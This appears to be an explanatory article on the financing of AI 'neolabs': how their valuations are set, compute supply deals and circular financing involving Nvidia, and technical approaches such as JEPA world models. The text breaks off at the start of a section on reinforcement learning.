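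Google couldn't keep Dean and Ghemawat, but it has invested in their new company, Discovery Loop. In the memo announcing Dean's departure, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai promised that the company would continue to work with the two men as "a founding investor and Cloud partner". The two companies also plan to collaborate on software for machine-learning research. Alphabet will share in any profits, and Google gains a customer for its data centres. The arrangement is a little at odds with Dean's wish to escape the financial interests of a public company, since Alphabet now owns part of Discovery Loop. Dean's post doesn't give the size of Alphabet's stake.

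In his memo, Pichai named only Dean and Ghemawat, although Discovery Loop's website listed all four founders the same day. He also put Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, in charge of the lab, reporting directly to him. Some engineers saw this as a further loss of independence for DeepMind. A Google spokesperson said the lab would keep its research autonomy, but Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for long-term research, the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so he has to divide time and chips among them.

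## How do investors price a company that has no product?

A startup's pre-money valuation sets the price of each new share it sells. Suppose two founders own all 8 million shares of a startup. An investor accepts a pre-money valuation of $8 million and puts in $2 million. Each share costs $1, so the company issues 2 million new ones:

- post-money valuation: $8 million + $2 million = $10 million
- investor's share: 2 million ÷ 10 million = 20 percent
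- founders' share: 8 million ÷ 10 million = 80 percent

The founders still have 8 million shares, but they now own 80 percent of the company instead of all of it. Investors call this drop dilution. It equals the new money divided by the post-money valuation. If the company later raises $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, each share costs $4 and the company issues 2.5 million new ones. The founders' stake drops to 64 percent, worth $32 million. The first investor's stake drops to 16 percent, worth $8 million, four times what the investor paid.

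News reports often mix up pre-money and post-money valuations. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that Thinking Machines had raised close to $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, which excluded the new money. Most later articles give the valuation for the same deal as $12 billion, which includes it. When the lab then looked for money at a $50 billion valuation, The Decoder called that more than five times the previous round, and Leonis Capital called it about four times. The new figure is five times the pre-money valuation and a little over four times the post-money valuation.

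### How the budget affects the price

Thinking Machines had nothing to sell, so nobody could have calculated its $12 billion valuation from its accounts. A valuation depends partly on how much a lab wants to raise and what share of the company its owners are willing to give up. If a lab wants $2 billion and its owners will sell only a sixth of the company, they need investors who accept a $12 billion valuation.

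Other rounds follow the same pattern. Low's repost of the Wall Street Journal article puts Reflection AI's round at $2 billion, at a valuation of $8 billion. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a second round for the lab in October. In November, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Thinking Machines was in talks to raise another $5 billion.

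| Round | Money | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes, January 2026 | $0.18 billion | $1.5 billion | 12% |
| Humans&, January 2026 | $0.48 billion | $4.48 billion | 11% |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 22% |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 17% |
| Reflection AI, October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | 25% |
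| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 17% |
| Thinking Machines, in talks, November 2026 | $5 billion | $45 billion | 11% |

The highest valuation is 30 times the lowest, while the largest share sold is only a little over twice the smallest. (The table assumes that the reported valuations of Flapping Airplanes and Reflection include the new money. If they don't, the shares sold were 11, 14 and 20 percent.) Seven rounds are a small sample, but they suggest a neolab's valuation depends heavily on its budget. Founders who expect to raise money several more times can't sell half the company in the first round, so a lab with expensive experiments needs a high valuation to pay for them. Investors can still refuse, and they need some reason to think the lab is worth the price.

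### Signals used in place of revenue

Revenue would be of limited help in pricing these labs, even if more of them had it. Mistral and the robotics company Skild are both valued at $14 billion, according to 新浪科技's translation of the Leonis report. That is 35 times Mistral's annual recurring revenue and about 470 times Skild's revenue.

The founders' records matter most at the beginning. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) thought a $2 billion seed round for Mira Murati's new company would be jarring but not implausible, because investors were eagerly chasing AI startups with "a certain pedigree". Murati had led the development of ChatGPT and GPT-4 at OpenAI. Flapping Airplanes' founders had no such record, and their investors praised them in more personal terms. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* says of some entrepreneurs that "it doesn't matter what they're building", and that the firm had never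 felt this more strongly than when it met Ben and Asher Spector. One of its partners had known Asher since they were students at Harvard.

*Better Wings*, a post by Alphabet's venture firm GV, comes closer to offering evidence. Ben Spector had started Prod, an incubator that helped launch companies, including Cursor and Mercor, together valued at more than $50 billion. This is good evidence that he can spot talented people, but weaker evidence that he can find a better way to train AI models. The $50 billion is itself a sum of prices that venture investors agreed on.

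Investors also count a lab's researchers and look at where they worked before. A well-known hire can raise the valuation, and so can a large contract for compute. Radical Ventures argues that guaranteed compute for several years is now harder to get than capital, so a lab that has it can at least run its experiments. But the lab has to pay for the contract whether or not the experiments work.

Private test results come closest to measuring the research itself. A lab may show investors how its model performs on internal tests, usually without publishing the results. The lab chooses the test, the models it compares its own with, and the people who see the results. An investor considering two labs will probably see results from two different tests and have no way to compare them.

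Leonis objects that most of these signals describe what goes into the research. A lab with good researchers and plenty of chips is more likely to succeed, but its idea can still fail.

The eagerness of other investors is the weakest signal, because it is circular. When a lab's valuation rises quickly, investors take the rise as a sign of promise and offer more, which raises the valuation again. A high valuation at one lab can also make investment in another seem more reasonable. Fortune made Murati's $2 billion seem less strange by pointing to Safe Superintelligence, which also had no product and had reportedly reached a $30 billion valuation.

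Another firm's bid can be informative if that firm has checked the research itself. But a later investor can't easily tell whether five firms each checked it or one did and the other four relied on that check. Existing shareholders know more than outsiders, but they profit when the next round has a higher price. For example, Index, Sequoia and GV all invested in Flapping Airplanes in January and again in October.

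### Valuation as a recruiting tool

Because neolabs compete for researchers with shares, Leonis describes a high valuation as an input to the business more than a result of it. According to Low's repost, heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts. To match $300 million with shares, a lab would have to give up:

- 20 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.5 billion
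- 5 percent at $6 billion
- 0.75 percent at $40 billion

This loop is better founded than the one between investors, because the researchers who join can improve the lab's work. But the shares are worth $300 million only if the valuation is right, and a recruit who joins at $40 billion has less room for gains than one who joined at $1.5 billion. If the next round is at a lower price, the shares lose value just when the lab most needs to keep people. Flapping Airplanes avoids part of the problem by recruiting newcomers who would otherwise have started a doctorate or gone into quantitative finance.

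### The comparison with biotechnology

Venture funds have previously paid for years of uncertain research in biotechnology. A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. Phase I trials check its safety in a small group of people, phase II trials look for signs that it works, and phase III trials test it on many more patients. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. Before each trial, the company states which outcome it will measure, such as survival after two years.

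A clinical trial result gives outsiders a reason to change the price of a drug company. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion if approved, and investors give it a 10 percent chance of approval. Ignoring trial costs, the drug is worth $100 million today. If a good phase II result raises the chance to 30 percent, it is worth $300 million. Investors may disagree about the exact percentages, but they all see the same result.

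Neolabs have milestones too, but each lab has its own and most are private. Outsiders can't tell whether a lab's chance of success has risen from 10 percent to 30 percent, so its valuation can triple without any result they can examine. Failure is also harder to see. A drug that does no better than a placebo in phase III is usually abandoned, but a lab whose first idea fails can raise money to try another.

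The comparison with biotechnology has limits. Biotechnology investors can also be too optimistic, and a successful neolab may find customers within months because it doesn't have to wait for a regulator. But Leonis is right about the missing checkpoints, and the largest neolab rounds would be much easier to judge if labs agreed on a few public tests.

### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines' valuation has risen sharply on little public evidence. The lab first appeared in public in February 2025. In July it announced a $2 billion round at a $12 billion valuation, led by Andreessen Horowitz, with Nvidia, AMD, Accel and Cisco taking part. By November it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to Contrary Research. Its only product in that period was Tinker. Leonis thinks the $38 billion increase had more to do with investors' mood than with any public change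 in the research.

At the same time, the lab lost three of its six co-founders in four months. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz left for OpenAI in January. The Decoder reported that investors had become uneasy, and GV's Dave Munichiello told the Wall Street Journal that he now considers whether AI founders are "in it for 10 years" or "have four houses" to pay for.

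Murati's lab did not close its $50 billion round. By April 2026, nine members of its founding group had gone to Meta, OpenAI or xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). The departures may explain why the round did not close, since investors had paid largely for the team, but the price was high enough that it might have failed anyway. Before Meta began hiring the founders one by one, Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly offered about $1 billion for the whole company. The lab turned down the offer, which was about a twelfth of its seed valuation.

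In September the lab was in talks to raise money again. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the round at $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment, and later changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion. At a $40 billion valuation, a $1 billion round sells 2.4 percent of the company and a $6 billion round sells 13 percent. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, traced the details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its investors. The firm already owned shares and would benefit from the higher price. Nvidia was to supply about half the money, and a chip seller may accept a price that a venture fund wouldn't.

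In early November, the lab was still in talks to raise $5 billion. A source had told reporters in September that its revenue had passed $100 million a year (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*), which makes a $40 billion valuation at most 400 times revenue. The lab had also released its own models by then, so outsiders had much more to go on than a year earlier, yet the price under discussion was a fifth lower. It had also lost a third of its team (Стаценко, 2026, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*), so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the departures and how much to calmer investors.

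If the round closes on these terms, the lab's valuation will have risen from $12 billion to $40 billion, or 3.3 times. The seed investors' $2 billion would be worth about $6.7 billion on paper, ignoring any shares the lab has issued since, such as those Nvidia bought in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum.

Rothschild & Co notes that post-money valuations systematically overstate what private companies are worth because venture investors buy preferred stock, whose owners usually get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. If Thinking Machines had been sold for $2 billion after its seed round, investors with standard terms could have taken the full amount. The $12 billion valuation applies the price of these protected shares to every share in the company, including the founders' unprotected ones.

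### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab with no product, raised $180 million in January and $1 billion in October, in a round led by Index Ventures and Lux Capital. Stanciuc's article, which cites Bloomberg, identifies it as the lab that Rojas's headline says raised $1 billion in nine months. The nine months are the gap between the two rounds. By amount, the October round is in the top 1 percent of 3,497 comparable early rounds for American deep-technology companies, according to Dealroom data that Rojas cites.

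Both articles report that the valuation quadrupled, from $1.5 billion to $6 billion. The January investors' shares quadrupled only if $6 billion is the pre-money valuation. If it includes the new money, the company was worth $5 billion just before the round, and each share rose to 3.3 times its January price.

The lab's valuation per employee rose from about $136 million in January, when it had 11 employees, to roughly $250 million in October, when it had "a couple dozen". It still has no revenue, but it can offer investors a more specific plan. Besides training models on less data, the founders want to get more work out of each chip, and they have been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's processors. Asher Spector told Bloomberg that 10 percent more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable".

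He is probably right about that. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips would save roughly $1 billion. But investors can estimate only what success would be worth from the size of the market, not how likely the lab is to succeed or whether it could charge for the improvement before Nvidia or a rival found a similar one. Outsiders know little more about those points than they did in January.

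### What a successful lab returns

A technology can change the economy without making its investors rich. Leonis cites railways, which changed the economy but repeatedly wiped out their investors' capital. To show how this could happen with neolabs, it compares two labs that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion today, the same as Safe Superintelligence, and needs $15 billion more before it can sell anything. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs $300 million more.

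An investor's return depends on how much the company grows and how much later rounds dilute the stake:

return = (final value ÷ today's valuation) × (1 − later dilution)

Without dilution, the first lab would return $100 billion ÷ $32 billion, or about 3.1 times the investment, and the second would return 100 times. Leonis gives returns of 2.5 and 87 times, which imply dilution of about 20 percent for the first lab and 13 percent for the second. With 20 percent dilution, a tenfold return on the first lab would require a final value of 10 × $32 billion ÷ 0.8, or $400 billion.

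These dilution figures are fairly favorable to both labs, since they are consistent with each lab raising the rest of its money at about twice today's valuation. At today's valuation, dilution would be 32 percent (15 ÷ 47) for the first lab and 23 percent (0.3 ÷ 1.3) for the second.

The returns also show how likely success has to be for an investor to break even. If a failed lab returns nothing, the chance of success must be at least one divided by the return:

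| | $32 billion lab | $1 billion lab |
|---|---|---|
| Leonis's return at $100 billion | 2.5 times | 87 times |
| Chance needed to break even | 40% | 1.1% |
| Return if the lab raises money at today's price | 2.1 times | 77 times |
| Chance needed to break even | 47% | 1.3% |

Breaking even is a low standard for money that may be tied up for seven years. Investors who want to double their money in that time, which is about 10 percent a year, need twice the chance of success that they need to break even. With Leonis's returns, that is 80 percent for the expensive lab and 2.3 percent for the cheap one. Failed labs sometimes return part of the money because a larger company pays for the team. If investors in the expensive lab could count on getting half their stake back when it fails, they would break even with a 25 percent chance of success.

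The example makes the cheap lab look far better, and Leonis is a venture firm arguing that venture funds should prefer such labs. The example assumes both labs can reach $100 billion. Very few startups have, and a lab that needs only $0.3 billion may be working on something with a smaller market. The expensive lab might also become worth much more than $100 billion. If it reached Anthropic's $1.75 trillion, the same 20 percent dilution would leave investors with about 44 times their money, and they would break even with a 2.3 percent chance of that outcome. But Anthropic needed far more than $15 billion to get there, and a lab on the same path would dilute its early investors more.

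### One success and many failures

Most venture investors accept that most neolabs will fail. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Wall Street Journal that the "vast majority" would end up with something only slightly better than the alternatives, which in this market amounts to failure. Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs, argues that the one that reaches the frontier "may justify the entire portfolio".

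A fund that puts $50 million into each of 20 labs invests $1 billion in total. If all of them resemble Leonis's cheap lab and 19 fail completely, the one success returns 87 times its $50 million, or $4.35 billion, more than four times what the fund invested. If they all resemble the expensive lab, each success returns only $125 million, and the fund needs eight to get its money back. The argument that one big winner can make up for the failures therefore works much better at a valuation of $1 billion than at $32 billion, unless the winner becomes another Anthropic.

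Even with cheap labs, a fund needs luck. Suppose it backs 20 labs, each with an independent 2 percent chance of success. On average, the fund makes 1.74 times its money, but the chance that all 20 labs fail and it loses everything is about 67 percent (0.98²⁰). The funds with at least one success make enough to bring the average up.

Profits in real venture capital are similarly lopsided. The ranking that Rothschild & Co discusses covers more than 230,000 investments over 30 years, and its creators found that 5 percent of venture capitalists had made about 90 percent of the industry's profits. Rothschild & Co concludes that founders and investors must identify the right 5 percent. Some firms are probably better at choosing companies, but in the example above, a third of the funds made all the profits even though every fund's bets were equally good.

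## Where does the computing power come from, and what do its suppliers get in return?

A venture fund makes money on a neolab only if the lab's shares gain value, but a company that makes chips or rents out data centres can also make money from the lab's orders. Radical Ventures estimates that compute takes well over half of a typical neolab's spending, so these orders are large. Researchers are the other big cost, but there are few of them and they accept part of their pay in shares, while data-centre owners mostly want cash.

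### What a billion dollars buys

In mid-October 2026, customers were paying an average of about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53. At the lower price:

- $1 billion ÷ $2.74 ≈ 365 million chip-hours
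- 365 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 41,700 chips running day and night for a year

The example training run in the first section would take a single chip about 475 years, or 4.2 million hours. An H100 works at roughly the speed assumed there, so the run would cost about $11 million. $1 billion would pay for nearly 90 such runs, or 68 at the advertised price.

Training costs rise quickly with a model's size. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, needs 100 times as many operations. One such run would cost about $1.1 billion, not counting failed attempts, salaries or customers' use of the finished model.

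Newer chips are faster but cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so $1 billion would rent about 12,000 of them for a year. That is 3.5 times the October price of an H100, though the two prices were measured differently and H100 prices had also been rising. At those prices, a B200 saves a lab money only if it does more than 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100. A lab might still pay extra to finish an experiment sooner.

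### Why a guaranteed supply matters

Large training runs need thousands of connected chips in one place for weeks at a time. A lab can't put that together from a few hundred spare chips at each of a dozen providers. A lab with $1 billion but no reserved chips may spend months paying researchers who have nothing to run their experiments on. A rival with $300 million and a three-year compute contract can start immediately and knows what its compute will cost.

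This is why Radical Ventures thinks labs with guaranteed capacity could outpace better-funded competitors, though it names no lab that has done so. The shortage probably isn't equally severe for all chips. EconoTimes found 34 providers advertising H100s in a single week, so a small team with modest experiments can likely rent what it needs. Labs that want a very large cluster of the newest chips face a more serious shortage. If rental prices fall, a lab with a long contract still pays the old price.

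Neolabs can rent chips from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers, which also sell other cloud services. They can also rent from neoclouds, newer companies that do almost nothing except rent out chips for AI, according to Capacity's *What is circular financing*. A lab can also make a deal directly with Nvidia for a share of its future production. Venture firms can be suppliers too. The Information reported in September 2025 that Andreessen Horowitz managed thousands of Nvidia chips and rented them out, which helped it win deals with AI startups.

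### The usual deal, step by step

Many suppliers invest in the labs they supply. The following figures are invented, but the arrangement is typical:

1. A chip company pays $1 billion for new shares in a lab, at a post-money valuation of $10 billion. It now owns 10 percent.
2. The lab commits to the company's chips for several years. It buys them, or rents them from a cloud company that has bought them.
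3. Of the $1 billion, $600 million ends up paying for chips.
4. The chip company records $600 million in sales. The chips cost $200 million to make, so its gross profit is $400 million.

After subtracting that profit, the chip company has spent $600 million on its 10 percent stake, equivalent to investing at a $6 billion valuation. A venture fund in the same round invests at the full $10 billion valuation. This helps explain why a supplier can accept valuations that make other investors hesitate. But the discount is real only if the lab wouldn't have bought the chips anyway. Otherwise, the supplier has made an ordinary investment in an existing customer.

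Cloud companies can do the same with rented capacity, as Google has with Discovery Loop. The Leonis report, as translated by 新浪科技, describes other strategic investors that also have reasons to pay more than a venture fund would. For example, a defence contractor may want access to a lab's technology, and a large company may want intellectual property that its competitors don't have.

Nvidia owns shares in 34 of Leonis's 119 labs, or 29 percent, which is more than any venture firm. By October 2025 it had already made 60 startup investments of all kinds that year, more than in all of 2024, according to PitchBook figures in *Dealmaker: Why Nvidia Is Shying Away* (2025), a newsletter from The Information. The labs it backs are pursuing different and sometimes incompatible ideas, but that matters less to Nvidia than to most shareholders because nearly all of those ideas need chips.

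Nvidia says it doesn't require the companies it invests in to use its technology. The newsletter accepted that this might be true but still expected a significant part of Reflection AI's $2 billion round to go back to Nvidia. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, said his lab was working closely with Nvidia on its next generation of chips. A formal requirement would add little in a case like that. The investment may make more difference when a lab has been using a competitor's hardware. Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, and 卜, in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*, reported that the lab had previously relied mainly on Google's chips.

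### Nvidia and Thinking Machines

The best-documented deal between Nvidia and a neolab is the one it announced with Thinking Machines on 10 March 2026. Nvidia's announcement sets out these terms:

- **Hardware:** Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation of Nvidia chips that follows the B200 and B300.
- **Timing:** The agreement runs for several years, with the first deployment planned for early 2027.
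- **Use:** The lab will train its own models on the systems and run the platforms that let customers adapt them.
- **Joint work:** The companies will design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's hardware, and will try to give businesses, universities and scientists wider access to advanced and open models.
- **Investment:** Nvidia made a "significant investment" in the lab.

The industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power often limits how many chips a site can hold. One gigawatt is roughly what 750,000 homes use, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

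Neither Nvidia nor Thinking Machines disclosed the size of the investment or the price of the chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that the lab would buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The Financial Times put the supply arrangement at tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web (2026).

If the Financial Times is right, the hardware is worth at least ten times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in its seed round. The lab's revenue, a little over $100 million a year by September, would cover only a small fraction of that. The lab would have to raise much more money or rent the chips from another company. The companies haven't said which they plan, or what happens if the lab can't pay.

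If the lab raised $5 billion in the round it was negotiating in the autumn, Nvidia's half would be $2.5 billion, only an eighth of a $20 billion hardware bill. Unless the undisclosed March investment was very large, Nvidia is paying for only a small part of its own sales to the lab, and most of the money has to come from other investors, lenders and customers.

### Are the deals circular?

Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Built In's *AI circular financing* defines this as funding in which a supplier is also a major investor, so the money it invests comes back through purchases or long-term contracts.

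Critics worry first that these deals exaggerate demand. If Nvidia gives a lab $1 billion and the lab spends $600 million of it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's sales rise by $600 million even though the money came from Nvidia. Investors who see only the sales figure may overestimate demand, and Nvidia's suppliers may build more factories. The deals may also inflate valuations if other investors base their offers on a price that a supplier could afford only because it expected the lab's orders.

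Suppliers also back debt that finances AI projects. In August 2026, Nvidia planned to take responsibility for more of this debt. UBS analysts thought the plan raised further questions about circular financing, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026). Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities told Axios that the optimistic case assumed "infinite demand for AI".

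One common form of support is a residual value guarantee. Suppose a company borrows money to buy $100 million of chips, with the chips as security. The chip maker promises the lender that they will still be worth $40 million in four years. If they then sell for only $15 million, the chip maker pays the other $25 million. The guarantee makes the loan safer and therefore cheaper, and it costs the chip maker nothing while demand is strong. But used chips are most likely to lose their value when demand for AI is weak, so the chip maker would have to pay out just as its income from new chips fell.

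The US Federal Reserve examined these arrangements in November. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, chip makers often pair the guarantees with equity investments in the same borrowers, and the companies could lose far more in a downturn than their balance-sheet debts suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, had more than $3 trillion in leases that hadn't started, purchase commitments and guarantees, none of which count as debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that such opaque financing could worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had already listed circular financing among the three biggest risks to global financial stability, according to Capacity.

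The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed cautions that it isn't directly comparable with debt. Most of it has little to do with neolabs. Leonis's 119 labs have together raised about 3 percent of that amount. If several neolabs failed at once, their suppliers would lose some orders and investments, but a fall in demand from the frontier labs and cloud companies would do much more damage.

Nvidia's main answer is that the demand is real. In October The Information reported that the company had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called demand for them "off the charts" (Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’*). Nvidia's defenders add that its support helps smaller data-centre companies compete with Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which can pay for construction out of their own profits. Nvidia has good reason to want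 that competition, because three dominant buyers would have more power over its prices.

The defence is reasonable when someone outside the loop eventually pays. A neocloud that rents chips to a company with thousands of paying customers is meeting real demand, even if Nvidia helped it buy them. The defence is weaker for neolabs, because most have no customers and buy computing power with investors' money, so their demand will last only as long as that funding does. dcahn (2025), in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, argues that the deals have moved the risk of weak demand from the large cloud companies to neoclouds and chip makers. If so, Nvidia is taking on a risk that its biggest customers would rather not carry, in return for sales. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, could decide to take on less of that risk.

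### Announced money and cash in hand

A lab that announces a $2 billion round may have much less than that in the bank. Investors often pay in parts called tranches, each due on a set date or when the company meets a condition. For example, when OpenAI was raising money at an $830 billion valuation, SoftBank was expected to pay its $30 billion in three tranches of $10 billion over the year.

Conditions can depend on infrastructure or on research. A supplier may not want to pay for computing power until the building that will house the chips has electricity. Another investor may hold back money until a model reaches an agreed score on a test. An imaginary $2 billion round might consist of:

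| Part of the round | Amount | When the lab gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $500 million | At signing |
| Cash | $600 million | When a new data centre opens |
| Computing credits | $400 million | As the lab uses the supplier's chips |
| Cash | $500 million | When a model reaches the agreed score |

If the lab spends $40 million a month, the full $2 billion would last more than four years, but the cash it has at signing would last just over one year. The lab can't pay salaries with computing credits or spend them at a cheaper provider.

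The valuation can mislead in the same way. If a $2 billion round gives a post-money valuation of $10 billion, the business was valued at $8 billion before the round. If investors have paid only $500 million so far, the shareholders own that business, $500 million in cash, and a promise of another $1.5 billion, which may never arrive.

Tranches protect investors, who can stop paying if the research goes badly. But without a standard test of progress, the conditions for payment can measure it poorly. A lab might meet its target by training a model specifically for the agreed test, or miss it because the chips arrived six months late.

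The tens of billions of dollars attached to the Thinking Machines supply agreement are mostly money the lab would spend, so adding them to its funding would overstate how much it has raised.

### Jeff Bezos and state funds

Some of the largest backers are individuals rather than venture funds or suppliers. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, anchored the financing of Project Prometheus, according to Leonis. Nasdaq Private Market's *Fast and Furious* (2026) reports that the company raised $12 billion in June 2026 at a valuation of $41 billion. The new investors therefore hold 29 percent if that valuation includes their money and 23 percent if it doesn't. Bezos has also backed Humans& and Yann LeCun's AMI, according to a table in GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI: The Virgin Unicorns*. Someone investing a personal fortune can wait longer than a venture fund, which eventually has to return its investors'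 money.

Governments have another reason to invest. France has helped Mistral raise billions, and Radical Ventures attributes such support to a growing view that owning advanced models is a matter of national security. The firm also cites Cohere, a Canadian company in which it owns shares. In China, state and industrial funds have invested in humanoid robot labs. Leonis compares the most expensive and slowest neolab research with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which governments paid for to gain a capability rather than a profit.

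The comparison with the Manhattan Project is only partly convincing. The US government controlled that project, while a state fund with a small stake in a neolab can't stop its researchers from leaving for a foreign company. Owning part of a lab doesn't secure the lab's supply of chips either. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, is a shareholder in AMI, but so is Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

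## Which limits of current language models do neolabs try to overcome?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token. It gives a probability to each token that could come next, and training reduces

loss = −log p(next token | previous tokens)

averaged over all the text. If the model gave 90 percent to the token that actually came next, the loss is 0.11. At 50 percent it is 0.69 and at 1 percent it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

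Developers usually train the model further on tasks such as coding and mathematics, then release it. After release, the model can use whatever a user types into a conversation, but its parameters no longer change.

Neolab founders find fault with nearly every part of this procedure. Radical Ventures, which owns shares in World Labs, sorts the labs by technique. Leaving aside those that want AI to improve itself, it has five groups:

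| Approach | The complaint about language models | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Text contains too little about how the physical world behaves | AMI, World Labs |
| Reinforcement learning from experience | A model that imitates people can't get far beyond them | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
| Continual learning | The model stops learning once it is released | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
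| Text diffusion | Writing one token at a time is slow | Inception |
| Energy-based models | A likely sequence of tokens may still be a wrong answer | Logical Intelligence |

### World models

"World model" can mean two different things. *From language models to world models*, by the French data regulator CNIL, distinguishes between modelling the world as it is and Yann LeCun's aim of also predicting its possible future states.

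LeCun objects to predicting the future of a scene by generating the next video frame pixel by pixel, because most pixels aren't worth predicting. Nobody can work out how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model trained to do so will waste much of its capacity. AMI argues in its launch statement, which Conffab reposted, that generative prediction suits language better than noisy sensor data.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns each image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give a very simple version:

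1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, z.
2. A predictor takes z and the robot's next action, and predicts the list for the next image, ẑ.
3. The encoder turns the real next image into its own list, z′, and training reduces the gap between ẑ and z′.

loss = ‖ẑ − z′‖² + λ × SIGReg

The encoder can minimize the first term by giving every image the same list, which makes the predictor always right but teaches the model nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The SIGReg term prevents it by pushing the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the program projects it onto 1,024 random lines and checks the shape along each one. The constant λ sets the weight of the SIGReg term.

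A robot needs a picture of its goal to plan with the model. A program encodes the picture and uses the model to predict the outcomes of random sequences of actions. It keeps the sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the program plans again from the latest camera image.

The program does not draw images, which saves a lot of time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier JEPA model from Meta needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while planning with generated pixels took about four minutes. The model that Maes and colleagues built has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on a large ready-made image encoder.

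Long plans are harder because each prediction builds on the last, so errors add up. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI and several universities, describes a stack of several JEPA models. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the actual movements.

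In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 percent and used less computing power. The higher levels also kept track of the robot's position while losing the details of its legs, which fits LeCun's argument about leaves. But this hardly happened in tasks where an arm moves objects. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63 percent, and three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training clips were too short. All these comparisons are with other JEPA models.

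AMI's planner also succeeded in 70 percent of pick-and-place tasks on a real robot without additional training data, according to French Tech Journal. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, notes that the lab tested the planner with its own test, and that as of mid-November AMI had announced no models or benchmark results as a company.

World Labs generates images. According to the company's *Atlas* (2026), its latest model takes in text, images and depth maps, and ties every image to a camera position in three-dimensional space, so a user can ask for the view from any other position. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy World Labs in September for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026).

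Atlas produces each image with a method called rectified flow. In training, a program mixes a clean image with random noise, and the model learns which direction leads from one to the other:

mixture = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

loss = ‖predicted direction − (noise − image)‖²

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and takes small steps back along the predicted direction.

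When human raters judged which video model better followed an intended camera path, they preferred Atlas to five others in 75 to 94 percent of votes. Atlas had an advantage because it received the exact path as numbers, while its competitors got a description in words. In a fairer comparison, on rebuilding scenes from a few photographs, Atlas had an average error 12 percent lower than the best specialised open-source model and lost on only one of seven datasets. These are good results for graphics and for building robot simulations, but Atlas doesn't choose a robot's actions, so they provide little evidence about how a machine should plan, which is AMI's question.

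### Reinforcement learning from experience

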